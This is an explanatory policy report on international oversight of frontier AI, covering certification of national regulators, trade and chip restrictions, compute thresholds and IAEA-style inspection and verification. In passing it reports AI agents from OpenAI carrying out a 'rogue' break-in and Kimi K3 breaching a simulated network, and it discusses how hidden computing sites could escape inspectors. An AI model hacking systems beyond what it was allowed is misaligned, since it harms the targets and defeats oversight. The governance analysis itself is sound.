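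Similar state laws in the United States may already set a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto one because developers release their models nationwide. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

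A conflict over secrecy would be harder to solve. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen. If such an order were in force when the AI Office asked to test a model, the developer might have to either break US law by admitting European evaluators or risk a European fine by refusing them. The threat of withdrawal would also have no effect if the model's home government had already stopped its export.

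Governments can also retaliate. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission therefore has to consider the cost to European trade when it fines an American AI company, even if its legal case is strong.

Agreements between regulators could reduce some of these conflicts. A bill from the Illinois General Assembly would accept a developer's safety protocol if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The developer would then prepare one set of evidence for both markets. California and New York can already accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules.

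Regulators could also share what they learn. Both states keep incident reports out of public records, but New York's legislation lets the state's AI office pass them to "other governmental entities", which does not obviously exclude a foreign health ministry. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that is developing common testing methods.

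### Too few inspectors

The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. If the estimate of eighteen models with systemic risk is right, the Office has about two safety staff for each model. By comparison, METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

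Other regulators are at an earlier stage. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI office in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). By March only eight EU countries had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for the rules on AI products.

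With so few people, regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In an open letter, researchers, campaigners and members of the parliament called for the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on self-declaration.

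Staffing is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. New York and Illinois can charge their regulators' costs to the large developers, and the AI Office could pay for more staff the same way if EU legislators allowed it. The AI Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The triage vendor could use one to report that the developer had withheld information the Act requires it to share.

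### Countries with small markets

If country B is small and outside the EU, it has much less power over the developer, which can stop selling there. Small countries can pool their markets, as EU members do. A developer has to follow the same EU rules for models whether it wants German customers or sells only in Malta.

Country B could also rely on a larger market's rules. It might admit only products built on models that are lawfully on sale in the EU, or whose developers have signed the Code of Practice. This would be easy for B, and developers that already complied in Europe would have little reason to refuse. But B would have no say when the rules changed. CSIS notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent when the current frameworks were developed. The AI Office also assesses risks to the EU, and has no duty to find out whether the assistant understands how patients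 in B describe a stroke, or to tell B's hospitals when it starts to doubt a model.

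## The case for certifying countries and restricting trade with those that fail

A small country such as B achieves little by refusing one developer's products. But if B and many of its trading partners refused AI products from every country without a competent regulator, country A would have a strong reason to supervise its developer. B's officials would then only need to know whether A's regulator was doing its job.

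*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify countries instead of firms. Members would bar imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. The proposal leaves out military AI, because agreements on that would probably take much longer.

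### How the organisation would work

The IAIO would write its standards together with firms and national regulators. Each member would put the standards into its own law and supervise the companies on its territory. The IAIO would assess whether each member's law was adequate and whether its regulator could reliably enforce it. In the triage example, A's regulator would examine the developer, the IAIO would examine A's regulator, and B would check that A had a certificate.

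This arrangement keeps foreign inspectors out of the leading developers, where they might learn training methods that their own governments want. But B has to trust a regulator in A, which may be reluctant to be strict with a company that brings A jobs and tax revenue. The IAIO's assessors should catch a regulator that does nothing. They would find it harder to catch one that reads the developer's secret records but interprets them too leniently, because they may not be allowed to see those records.

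The IAIO could monitor firms on request for countries too small to run a regulator of this kind, while the home government kept the power to impose penalties. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. They suggest reserving some board seats for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries at the time, since those countries might otherwise not join.

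Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime, and that their trade policies would give others a reason to join.

### Three licences

Countries could meet the standards in different ways, but the 2023 proposal sketches one version, in which national law requires three kinds of licence.

- A model licence would cover the development and deployment of any model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 operations. Before training began, the firm would tell its regulator which data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The firm or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model, including who could modify or copy it.
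- A firm licence would cover companies that train with more than a set amount of compute. They would have to show that their systems were secure, that they had obeyed earlier rules and that they followed guidance on sharing models.
- A data centre licence would cover sites with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed firms and projects, and report customers who were training frontier models.

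The data centre licence supports the other two, because a firm that avoids its own licence still needs a data centre to train its models in. The two numbers are also reasonably consistent. If each chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do, 1,000 chips need about a month to reach 10^24 operations. A firm might split its training among several smaller sites, so regulators would also have to consider how close together the chips are and how well they are connected.

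Trager and colleagues want new liability laws alongside the licences because they think many injured people could not even bring a case under existing US law.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It cannot ground airlines itself, but individual countries can impose penalties. The US aviation authority assesses for itself whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards, and can keep out airlines from countries that don't. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the issuing country meets the ICAO minimum. ICAO also helps countries that fail. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

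The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits countries' compliance with its shipping rules, and likewise has no power to punish. Ports impose the penalties, by refusing a ship entry, detaining it or putting it through a slow and costly inspection.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7, combats money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check a country's laws against 40 recommendations, then use 11 outcomes to judge how well the system works. The second step is meant to expose countries that copy a model law on suspicious payments but never investigate any. FATF places countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks and governments more cautious about dealing with them.

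| Body | What it assesses | Who imposes the penalty | What the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | A country's oversight of aviation | Other countries' aviation authorities | Its airlines may lose the right to fly there |
| IMO | A country's compliance with shipping rules | Other countries' ports | Refusal, detention or extra inspections of its ships |
| FATF | A country's laws against money laundering, and their results | Governments and banks | Slower, costlier or restricted financial dealings |
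| IAIO (proposed) | A country's AI rules and its ability to enforce them | Members' trade authorities | Bars on AI imports, and possibly on exports of chips and models |

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to assess outcomes, as FATF does. For AI, an assessor might ask whether the regulator knows which large training runs are under way, and whether it learns of serious incidents before the press reports them. An assessor who looked only at statutes would count California's frontier AI law in the state's favour, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

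The comparison with aircraft and ships is weaker on enforcement, because aircraft have to land and ships have to dock, and officials can see which country each comes from. FATF is a closer model for software, since money also crosses borders electronically. But most money passes through banks, which need licences and can lose them. AI has fewer such gatekeepers, though cloud providers and large buyers such as hospitals could enforce some of the restrictions.

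### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Trade sanctions often suffer from free riding. Every government would like the others to punish an offender while its own importers keep buying from the cheapest supplier. If enough governments reason this way, nobody enforces the sanctions.

Trager and colleagues offer a stronger version of their scheme to prevent this. After a transition period, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law included the trade restrictions. A member that went on buying from uncertified countries would risk its own exports to every other member. Governments usually have to organise before they can punish a country, but under this scheme enforcement would happen by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules.

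The reversal is only partial, because somebody still has to withdraw the certificate of a member that ignores its duty. If that member is a large country, this takes as much courage as imposing any other sanction. Withdrawal would also hurt every AI exporter in the country, including those that had done nothing wrong. The IAIO might therefore hesitate too long. A warning list like FATF's would give it a milder measure to use first.

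The stronger version is also harder to launch, and if a key country left, others might follow until the group fell back to the weaker version or broke up.

### When joining pays

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives depend on the size of the group. Country A exports $20 billion of AI products a year. It loses 25 cents of income for every dollar of lost sales, because its workers and investors can earn the rest in other ways. Meeting the IAIO's standards would cost A $1 billion a year, mostly from delayed releases and partly from funding the regulator.

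Let *s* be the share of A's AI exports that members of the IAIO buy. If A stays out, losing those sales costs it $5 billion × *s* a year. If members buy 10% of its exports, A loses $0.5 billion a year, which is less than the cost of compliance. At 20% the two are equal, and above 20% A saves money by joining.

The duty to enforce would also require A to stop importing AI products from countries outside the group. If AI imports from all countries together bring A benefits worth $2 billion a year more than it pays for them, and members supply the same share *s* of these imports, joining would cost $1 billion plus $2 billion × (1 − *s*). A gains by joining only if 5*s* is greater than 3 − 2*s*, so *s* must exceed three sevenths, or about 43%.

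| Members' share of A's AI trade | Yearly loss if A stays out | Yearly cost of joining without the duty to enforce | Yearly cost of joining with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 20% | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 43% | $2.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 60% | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 80% | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion |

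So the duty to enforce costs the most when the group is small, and the founders pay most of it. If every country outside were like A, a group with 30% of the market would stop growing, while a group with 45% would attract them all. If members also refused to sell chips to outsiders, and this cost A another $1.2 billion a year, A would gain from joining once members had only about 26% of the market.

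On the same figures, one departure could break up the group. Suppose A has joined, the other members account for 50% of its AI trade, and then a country that accounts for 25% leaves. Membership now costs A $2.5 billion a year and saves it only $1.25 billion, so A would leave too, making membership less attractive for those who remain. If the remaining members dropped the duty to enforce, A's cost would fall to $1 billion and it would stay.

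The example leaves out the benefit of safer AI to A's own people, which could be large enough to justify the standards without any trade threat. It also leaves out retaliation and the harm a ban does to members. If A's developers make the best models in the world, a ban stops B's hospitals from using them. B might reasonably decide that a good assistant from a poorly supervised country would save more stroke patients than a worse one from a certified country.

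### Withholding chips

Chips are easier to control than software, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a rule that divided the world into three tiers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

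That rule resembled the IAIO's export restrictions, but its tiers mostly followed alliances rather than the quality of a country's AI regulation. Several allies in the middle tier objected. Under the IAIO, such a country could improve its position by building a better regulator. That would not guarantee it a supply of chips, because Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for exports but not sufficient. To keep a refused buyer from going to another member, they would also borrow a practice from the groups that control missile and nuclear technology, whose members agree not to undercut one another when one of them refuses a sale.

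The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows how export controls can go wrong. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and government users in allied countries. The US government had published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, but by then the French president had warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

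Woodward and Rogoyski draw a comparison with satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States could deny them the GPS signal. If countries come to see chip exports as equally unreliable, they will spend heavily on alternatives, and the sanction will lose its force. A published standard that any country can meet would give them less reason to do so, particularly if a certificate came with a promise of continued supply. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments without frontier developers to negotiate such guarantees.

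The threat also depends heavily on the United States and China, which control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A group without either country could still have some leverage if it included Taiwan, home to the leading AI chip manufacturer, but Taiwan would take a serious risk by using that leverage.

### Imports without a customs post

An import ban on AI is harder to enforce than one on cars. The triage assistant can run on a server in A and send B's hospitals only a ranking of patients. B could forbid its hospitals from buying the service and order local internet companies to block it, which would stop most ordinary customers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and say that export control systems will have to evolve.

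Including "supply chains" in the ban makes the task even larger. One suggested import rule would require any AI involved in a product's development to come from a certified country. This might cover a toy whose designer had asked a chatbot from an uncertified country for ideas, which no inspector could detect by examining the toy. The timber trade manages something similar by certifying every company that handles the wood, but it has a physical material to follow from the forest to the finished product. A workable ban would probably have to be limited to products that contain an AI model and services that run on one.

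Open-weight models are a more serious gap, because nobody has to import them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. Once they are public, an engineer in B with enough computing power can run the model without permission from Moonshot, China or the IAIO. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A model that sometimes succeeds at a serious attack is still worth regulating.

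B could still keep such a model out of its hospitals by refusing to approve products built on it, but stopping criminals from downloading it would be harder. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, because the software and the knowledge behind it had spread anyway.

The proposal deals with this before release by having a certified country's regulator decide which models a firm could share. A firm that published one without permission could lose its licence. This would work well for developers in certified countries. Against developers elsewhere, members could only threaten to restrict trade, and a company that gives its model away may have few exports to lose. The threat would then work only if the company's government cared about the country's other exporters.

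### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating one member's products worse than another's, as they would if they restricted trade with countries that fail certification. The rules have exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health and for essential security interests. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that AI restrictions could qualify, as long as they are not arbitrary and do not merely protect local industry.

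A government that relied on the health exception would have to show that its ban was necessary. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. The aim would be easy to defend. An international standard would also help, because trade rules give such standards weight. Trager and colleagues conclude that the restrictions would probably pass this test if they reduced the risks effectively.

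They are perhaps too confident about the alternatives to banning a whole country's products. B could restrict trade less by admitting any product whose developer had passed a strict independent audit, wherever it came from. WTO judges dealt with a similar question in 1998. The United States had barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, even when the boat that caught the shrimp had used turtle-safe nets. The judges accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, which in effect required other countries to copy the American programme. In 2001, after the United States had made serious efforts to negotiate, they upheld a revised version that accepted comparably effective programmes.

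An IAIO that judged countries by results, and consulted them before excluding them, would therefore have a fairly strong legal case. It might also have to admit well-audited firms from uncertified countries. That would be fairer to the firms but would reduce the pressure on their governments, because the most important exporters could get their own exemptions and stop lobbying for a better regulator.

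The security exception gives governments more freedom, because it covers action that a government itself "considers necessary". But if members relied on it often, other countries could cite the same wording to protect their own AI industries.

### Compute thresholds

The 10^24 threshold dates from 2023, and Trager and colleagues expected it to need regular revision. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more dangerous over time.

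Anthropic's chief science officer reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The US state laws and South Korea's use 10^26 as their threshold, so most of these models would fall below it. The IAIO's example threshold is a hundred times lower and might still catch them, but it would also catch many ordinary models, and regulators would have to spend time licensing products that raise no concerns.

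backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If a frontier model takes less computing than people had assumed, a hidden project needs fewer chips. Vladimir Nesov replies there that Kaplan wrote of "most" models, so the strongest ones may well have taken more than 10^26. In his view, the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities turn out to need. He also estimates that training methods new in 2026 cut the requirement by a factor of about three.

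If developers cut the computation needed to train a given model to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A site with 1,000 H100 chips, which would need about eight years to train that model today, could then train it in about a month. The data centre threshold would therefore have to fall as well, and each reduction would increase the number of sites to inspect.

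Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep the thresholds current by comparing how much compute recent models used with how well they score on tests, which wouldn't require learning anyone's trade secrets. The country with the newest methods might still be reluctant to cooperate, because if it asked for a threshold ten times lower, rivals could guess that its companies had found a way to train models with less compute.

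A standard could instead use a measure of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better methods lower the loss even when the compute stays the same, so a loss threshold would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in response, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One problem is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, such as skill at writing code. Outsiders also cannot estimate loss from the number of chips in a building, so they would depend more on what the company told them.

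### Later variants

Some later proposals would restrict training or chips instead of trade in AI products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training above a set amount of compute. It uses numerical caps because they leave governments less room to argue over wording, and these caps, too, are meant to be revised. Haydn Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), would apply the idea of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the most advanced AI chips. Neither approach requires identifying the AI inside a toy or a hospital service, but both need more intrusive checks than the IAIO's founders would have to accept.

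Writing a common standard is also a more concrete problem now that many countries have their own AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 127 prohibitions, mostly on manipulation, harm to children and violations of human rights. Older laws already forbid the conduct in these areas, so a government only has to extend them to AI. Bans on dangerous capabilities matter most for frontier models, but only a few of the twenty jurisdictions have them. The rules also differ in form. France, Germany, Singapore, Chile and Peru use only absolute bans, while some others allow an activity under conditions. An agreement written in one form is awkward to carry out in the other.

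This favours the flexible standards in the 2023 proposal, under which a country can choose its own legal method if the result is good enough. But the assessors then have to decide whether two quite different laws are equally effective, and a government that fails will say the decision was political.

Researchers have started to make such comparisons without trade penalties. Qiao and colleagues grade countries' rules for AI agents in tiers, and a country reaches the top two only if its regulators have taken action as well as written rules. They also check whether countries recognise one another's certificates, join in investigations and have made rulings about foreign AI providers. A low grade has no consequences for a country at present, so its government has little reason to hide evidence or dispute the method. It would be much more likely to do so if its companies' ability to export depended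 on the grade.

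## The case for an international agency with its own inspectors

Under the certification scheme, the developer in country A would still answer only to A's regulator. Supporters of an international agency think this relies too much on A when the danger crosses borders. If the developer releases a model that helps terrorists make a virus, people may die in every country, but the profit and prestige of an early release go mostly to A. A's officials also know that if they delay a model for six months, a rival country may overtake them.

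According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lawmakers in the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, appear to have retreated from stricter proposals so as not to fall behind each other. Either country might accept a limit if it were confident that the other was keeping to the same one. An international agency could provide that confidence by sending inspectors who do not work for the government whose companies they are checking.

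The agency would cover only the few AI models whose worst failure could do serious harm in countries that never accepted the risk. It would not be needed for the triage assistant, because if the product misses strokes in country B, B's regulator can remove it from the country's hospitals.

### How nuclear inspection works

The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its role grew with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Each country settles the details of these inspections in a separate agreement with the agency.

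1. Declaration: the country gives the agency an inventory of its nuclear material and the designs of the buildings that hold it.
2. Monitoring: the agency puts seals and cameras on the material and studies satellite images.
3. Inspection: inspectors visit, measure the material and compare it with the inventory. They also take dust samples, which can reveal work that the country did not declare.
4. Finding: if material is missing or the country blocks access, the inspectors report this to the agency's head, who takes it to a board of 35 governments. The board decides whether the country has broken its agreement.
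5. Referral: the board reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA can withdraw its technical help from a country, but it cannot fine a government or close a reactor. Its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether referral counts as enforcement. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration, and the board referred the case the next year. Other governments failed to stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

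Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the IAEA as a model for AI against critics who call the agency a failure. Its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but they are now extensive, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the agency. An AI agency could also start small, perhaps with the ten largest data centres.

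Other objections are harder to answer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that governments reacted in unison to the bombing of Hiroshima but still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The NPT also does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full inspections, and they have voluntarily opened only some civilian sites. An AI treaty on those terms would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place.

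### What the proposals would forbid

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four types of institution. One is a scientific commission that would build agreement about risks, and the UN set up a panel of this kind in 2025. Another would spread access to AI in poorer countries, and a third would do safety research. Only the fourth, a governance organisation, would set standards and possibly check compliance. It could rely on countries' own reports or go as far as inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder.

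OpenAI's leaders had suggested a similar international authority in May 2023, one that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Belfield's agency would monitor firms and computing clusters directly instead of certifying countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for the UN to convene an agency by 2028, beginning with talks between the United States and China.

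Two proposals from 2025 are more like treaties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's conditional AI safety treaty would require audits of a developer's models, security and management above a set compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the treaty would let its members verify one another's compliance.

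The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. MIRI thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and may use only methods on an approved list. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group of chips small enough to go unmonitored could not easily exceed the limit.

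| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would inspect | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | Advanced AI that does not meet international standards | Possibly nobody, with countries reporting on themselves; at most, international inspectors | Possible loss of access to AI technology or computing power, and import bans |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Development above a compute threshold without audits | Auditors, under a network of AI safety institutes | The institutes could halt development |
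| The MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A technical body, alongside US and Chinese intelligence agencies | Diplomacy and sanctions, then other ways of disrupting the project |
| *The Open-Weight Paradox* | AI that breaks negotiated safety standards | A multilateral body, using checks built into chips | Compulsory repairs and closer monitoring, then suspension of the certificate |

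The MIRI draft is by far the strictest proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a compute limit. Their bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, though many might have needed a licence. A ban at 10^24 would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that used about four times that much compute. The proposals therefore agree on the need for inspectors but disagree about whether today's frontier models should be allowed.

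### What inspectors could count

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: controlling the chips at known sites, making sure new chips go only to such sites, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first feasible because inspectors can, as a last resort, have a building's electricity cut off. The second is feasible because so few companies make the parts. One Dutch firm makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, one Taiwanese firm makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the memory.

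Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It could place only 15% of the total in particular buildings, though it limited its search to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

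A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding it.

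These limits are a serious problem for a strict treaty. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in about a month. One with 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than ten months, which is more computing than most of the 2026 Claude models took. Inspectors could be fairly sure of catching an enormous secret project, but they might miss one big enough to train a model close to the current frontier.

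At known sites, inspectors can count chips and also check how they were used. During a declared training run, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the training data. Inspectors would then repeat a short stretch of the training from one copy and check whether it produced the next. They would also add up the computing used by all the declared work and compare it with what the site could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which can perform about 10^25 operations in a month, and the declared work accounts for 7 × 10^24. If power records show that the chips were busy all month, about 3 × 10^24 operations are unaccounted for, enough for three training runs at MIRI's limit.

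Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Security features inside AI chips could log the chips' activity, network taps could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure their power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ratings and estimates in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and the two studies show that the methods vary greatly in readiness.

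| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a known site holds the declared chips | Visits | Usable now |
| Whether a company is hiding something | Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Whether a hidden site exists | Satellites, power records and intelligence | Good above 10 megawatts, poor below it or where a government hides the site |
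| Where a chip is | Timed signals between the chip and trusted servers | Near term |
| Whether a training run happened as declared | Repeating parts of it | Needs research |
| How much work a chip has done | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread widely |

The timed signals limit how far away a chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a global system would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods first on US export controls, where they would be useful even if no treaty followed.

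Researchers reach quite different overall conclusions about verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers verification of many agreements likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries concerned. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. These conclusions can both be right, because inspectors can partly substitute for missing technology. A government that accepts resident inspectors in its data centres needs fewer chips with verification features, but it has to want the treaty much more. Company records raise the same problem, since Brundage and colleagues did not yet consider their highest audit level feasible in January 2026.

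### Why behaviour is harder to verify than chips

Unlike plutonium in a sealed store, an AI model can change between inspectors' visits. Its behaviour depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the filters around it, and the developer can change all of these in an afternoon without moving any chips. Further training can also change a model considerably while using far less computing than the original run, which is why MIRI sets a lower limit, 10^23 operations, for additional training of existing models.

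Inspectors could still confirm that the developer ran an agreed test on an agreed model and that the score was genuine. They could then compare digital fingerprints to check that the large data centres serving the public were running the same model. But Baker and colleagues point out that somebody must separately work out whether the rule achieves its purpose. A verified score below some limit on a weapons test is reassuring only if models below that limit are safe.

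Inspectors can count the chips in a building today, but they can't verify a claim about a model's behaviour in the same way, because the claim covers requests that nobody has made yet. Baker and colleagues also limit their methods to uses of thousands of chips over several months. A hospital could run an open-weight model on a few chips, far fewer than the agency would monitor. Even with a strong agency, B's regulator would have to find out for itself whether the triage assistant recognises strokes in B's patients.

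### A treaty without inspectors

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join.

A government that ratifies the convention must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have rules for assessing and reducing risks, give people an effective way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. If B joined and its public hospitals used the triage assistant, B would have to assess the effects on patients and keep enough information for an injured patient to challenge what happened.

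The duties are looser for private companies. Each government can either apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the rules and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so little should change for a developer that already complies with the Act.

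*Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), from the AI policy campaign group CAIDP, describes the treaty as covering the whole life of an AI system. But the treaty has large exemptions. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to work that protects national security. It also generally exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The treaty would therefore mostly not apply to a dangerous model still in training, which is the main concern of those who want inspectors.

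Each government must set up or name its own oversight body, and must report to a conference of all the members within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect a company or fine anyone. Unless a country's own courts enforced the treaty, a government that ignored it would face little more than criticism.

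Even this mild treaty has been slow to take effect. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member.

### Leaked secrets

Companies fear that inspectors will pass their training methods to competitors, and governments fear that inspectors will pass them to rival states. MIRI accepts this risk as a real drawback of its plan. Baker and colleagues want equipment that analyses confidential data on site and shows inspectors only whether the developer has complied. Each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*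 (2026) proposes one such device, still only a schematic design, which would tap the traffic entering and leaving a computing cluster so that both sides could trust a later check.

Such devices are a good long-term answer, but information would be most likely to leak in the treaty's first years, before the devices work. Until then, inspectors need close physical access to the chips, as MIRI's plan assumes at the start. A first agreement could reduce this risk by letting inspectors count chips and read power meters while keeping them away from the models. A government might accept these inspections, though inspectors would learn less about what the chips were doing.

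### Slow amendments

Treaties usually change slowly. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA. Governments took until 1997 to agree on a model for wider inspections, and each country could still decide whether to accept it.

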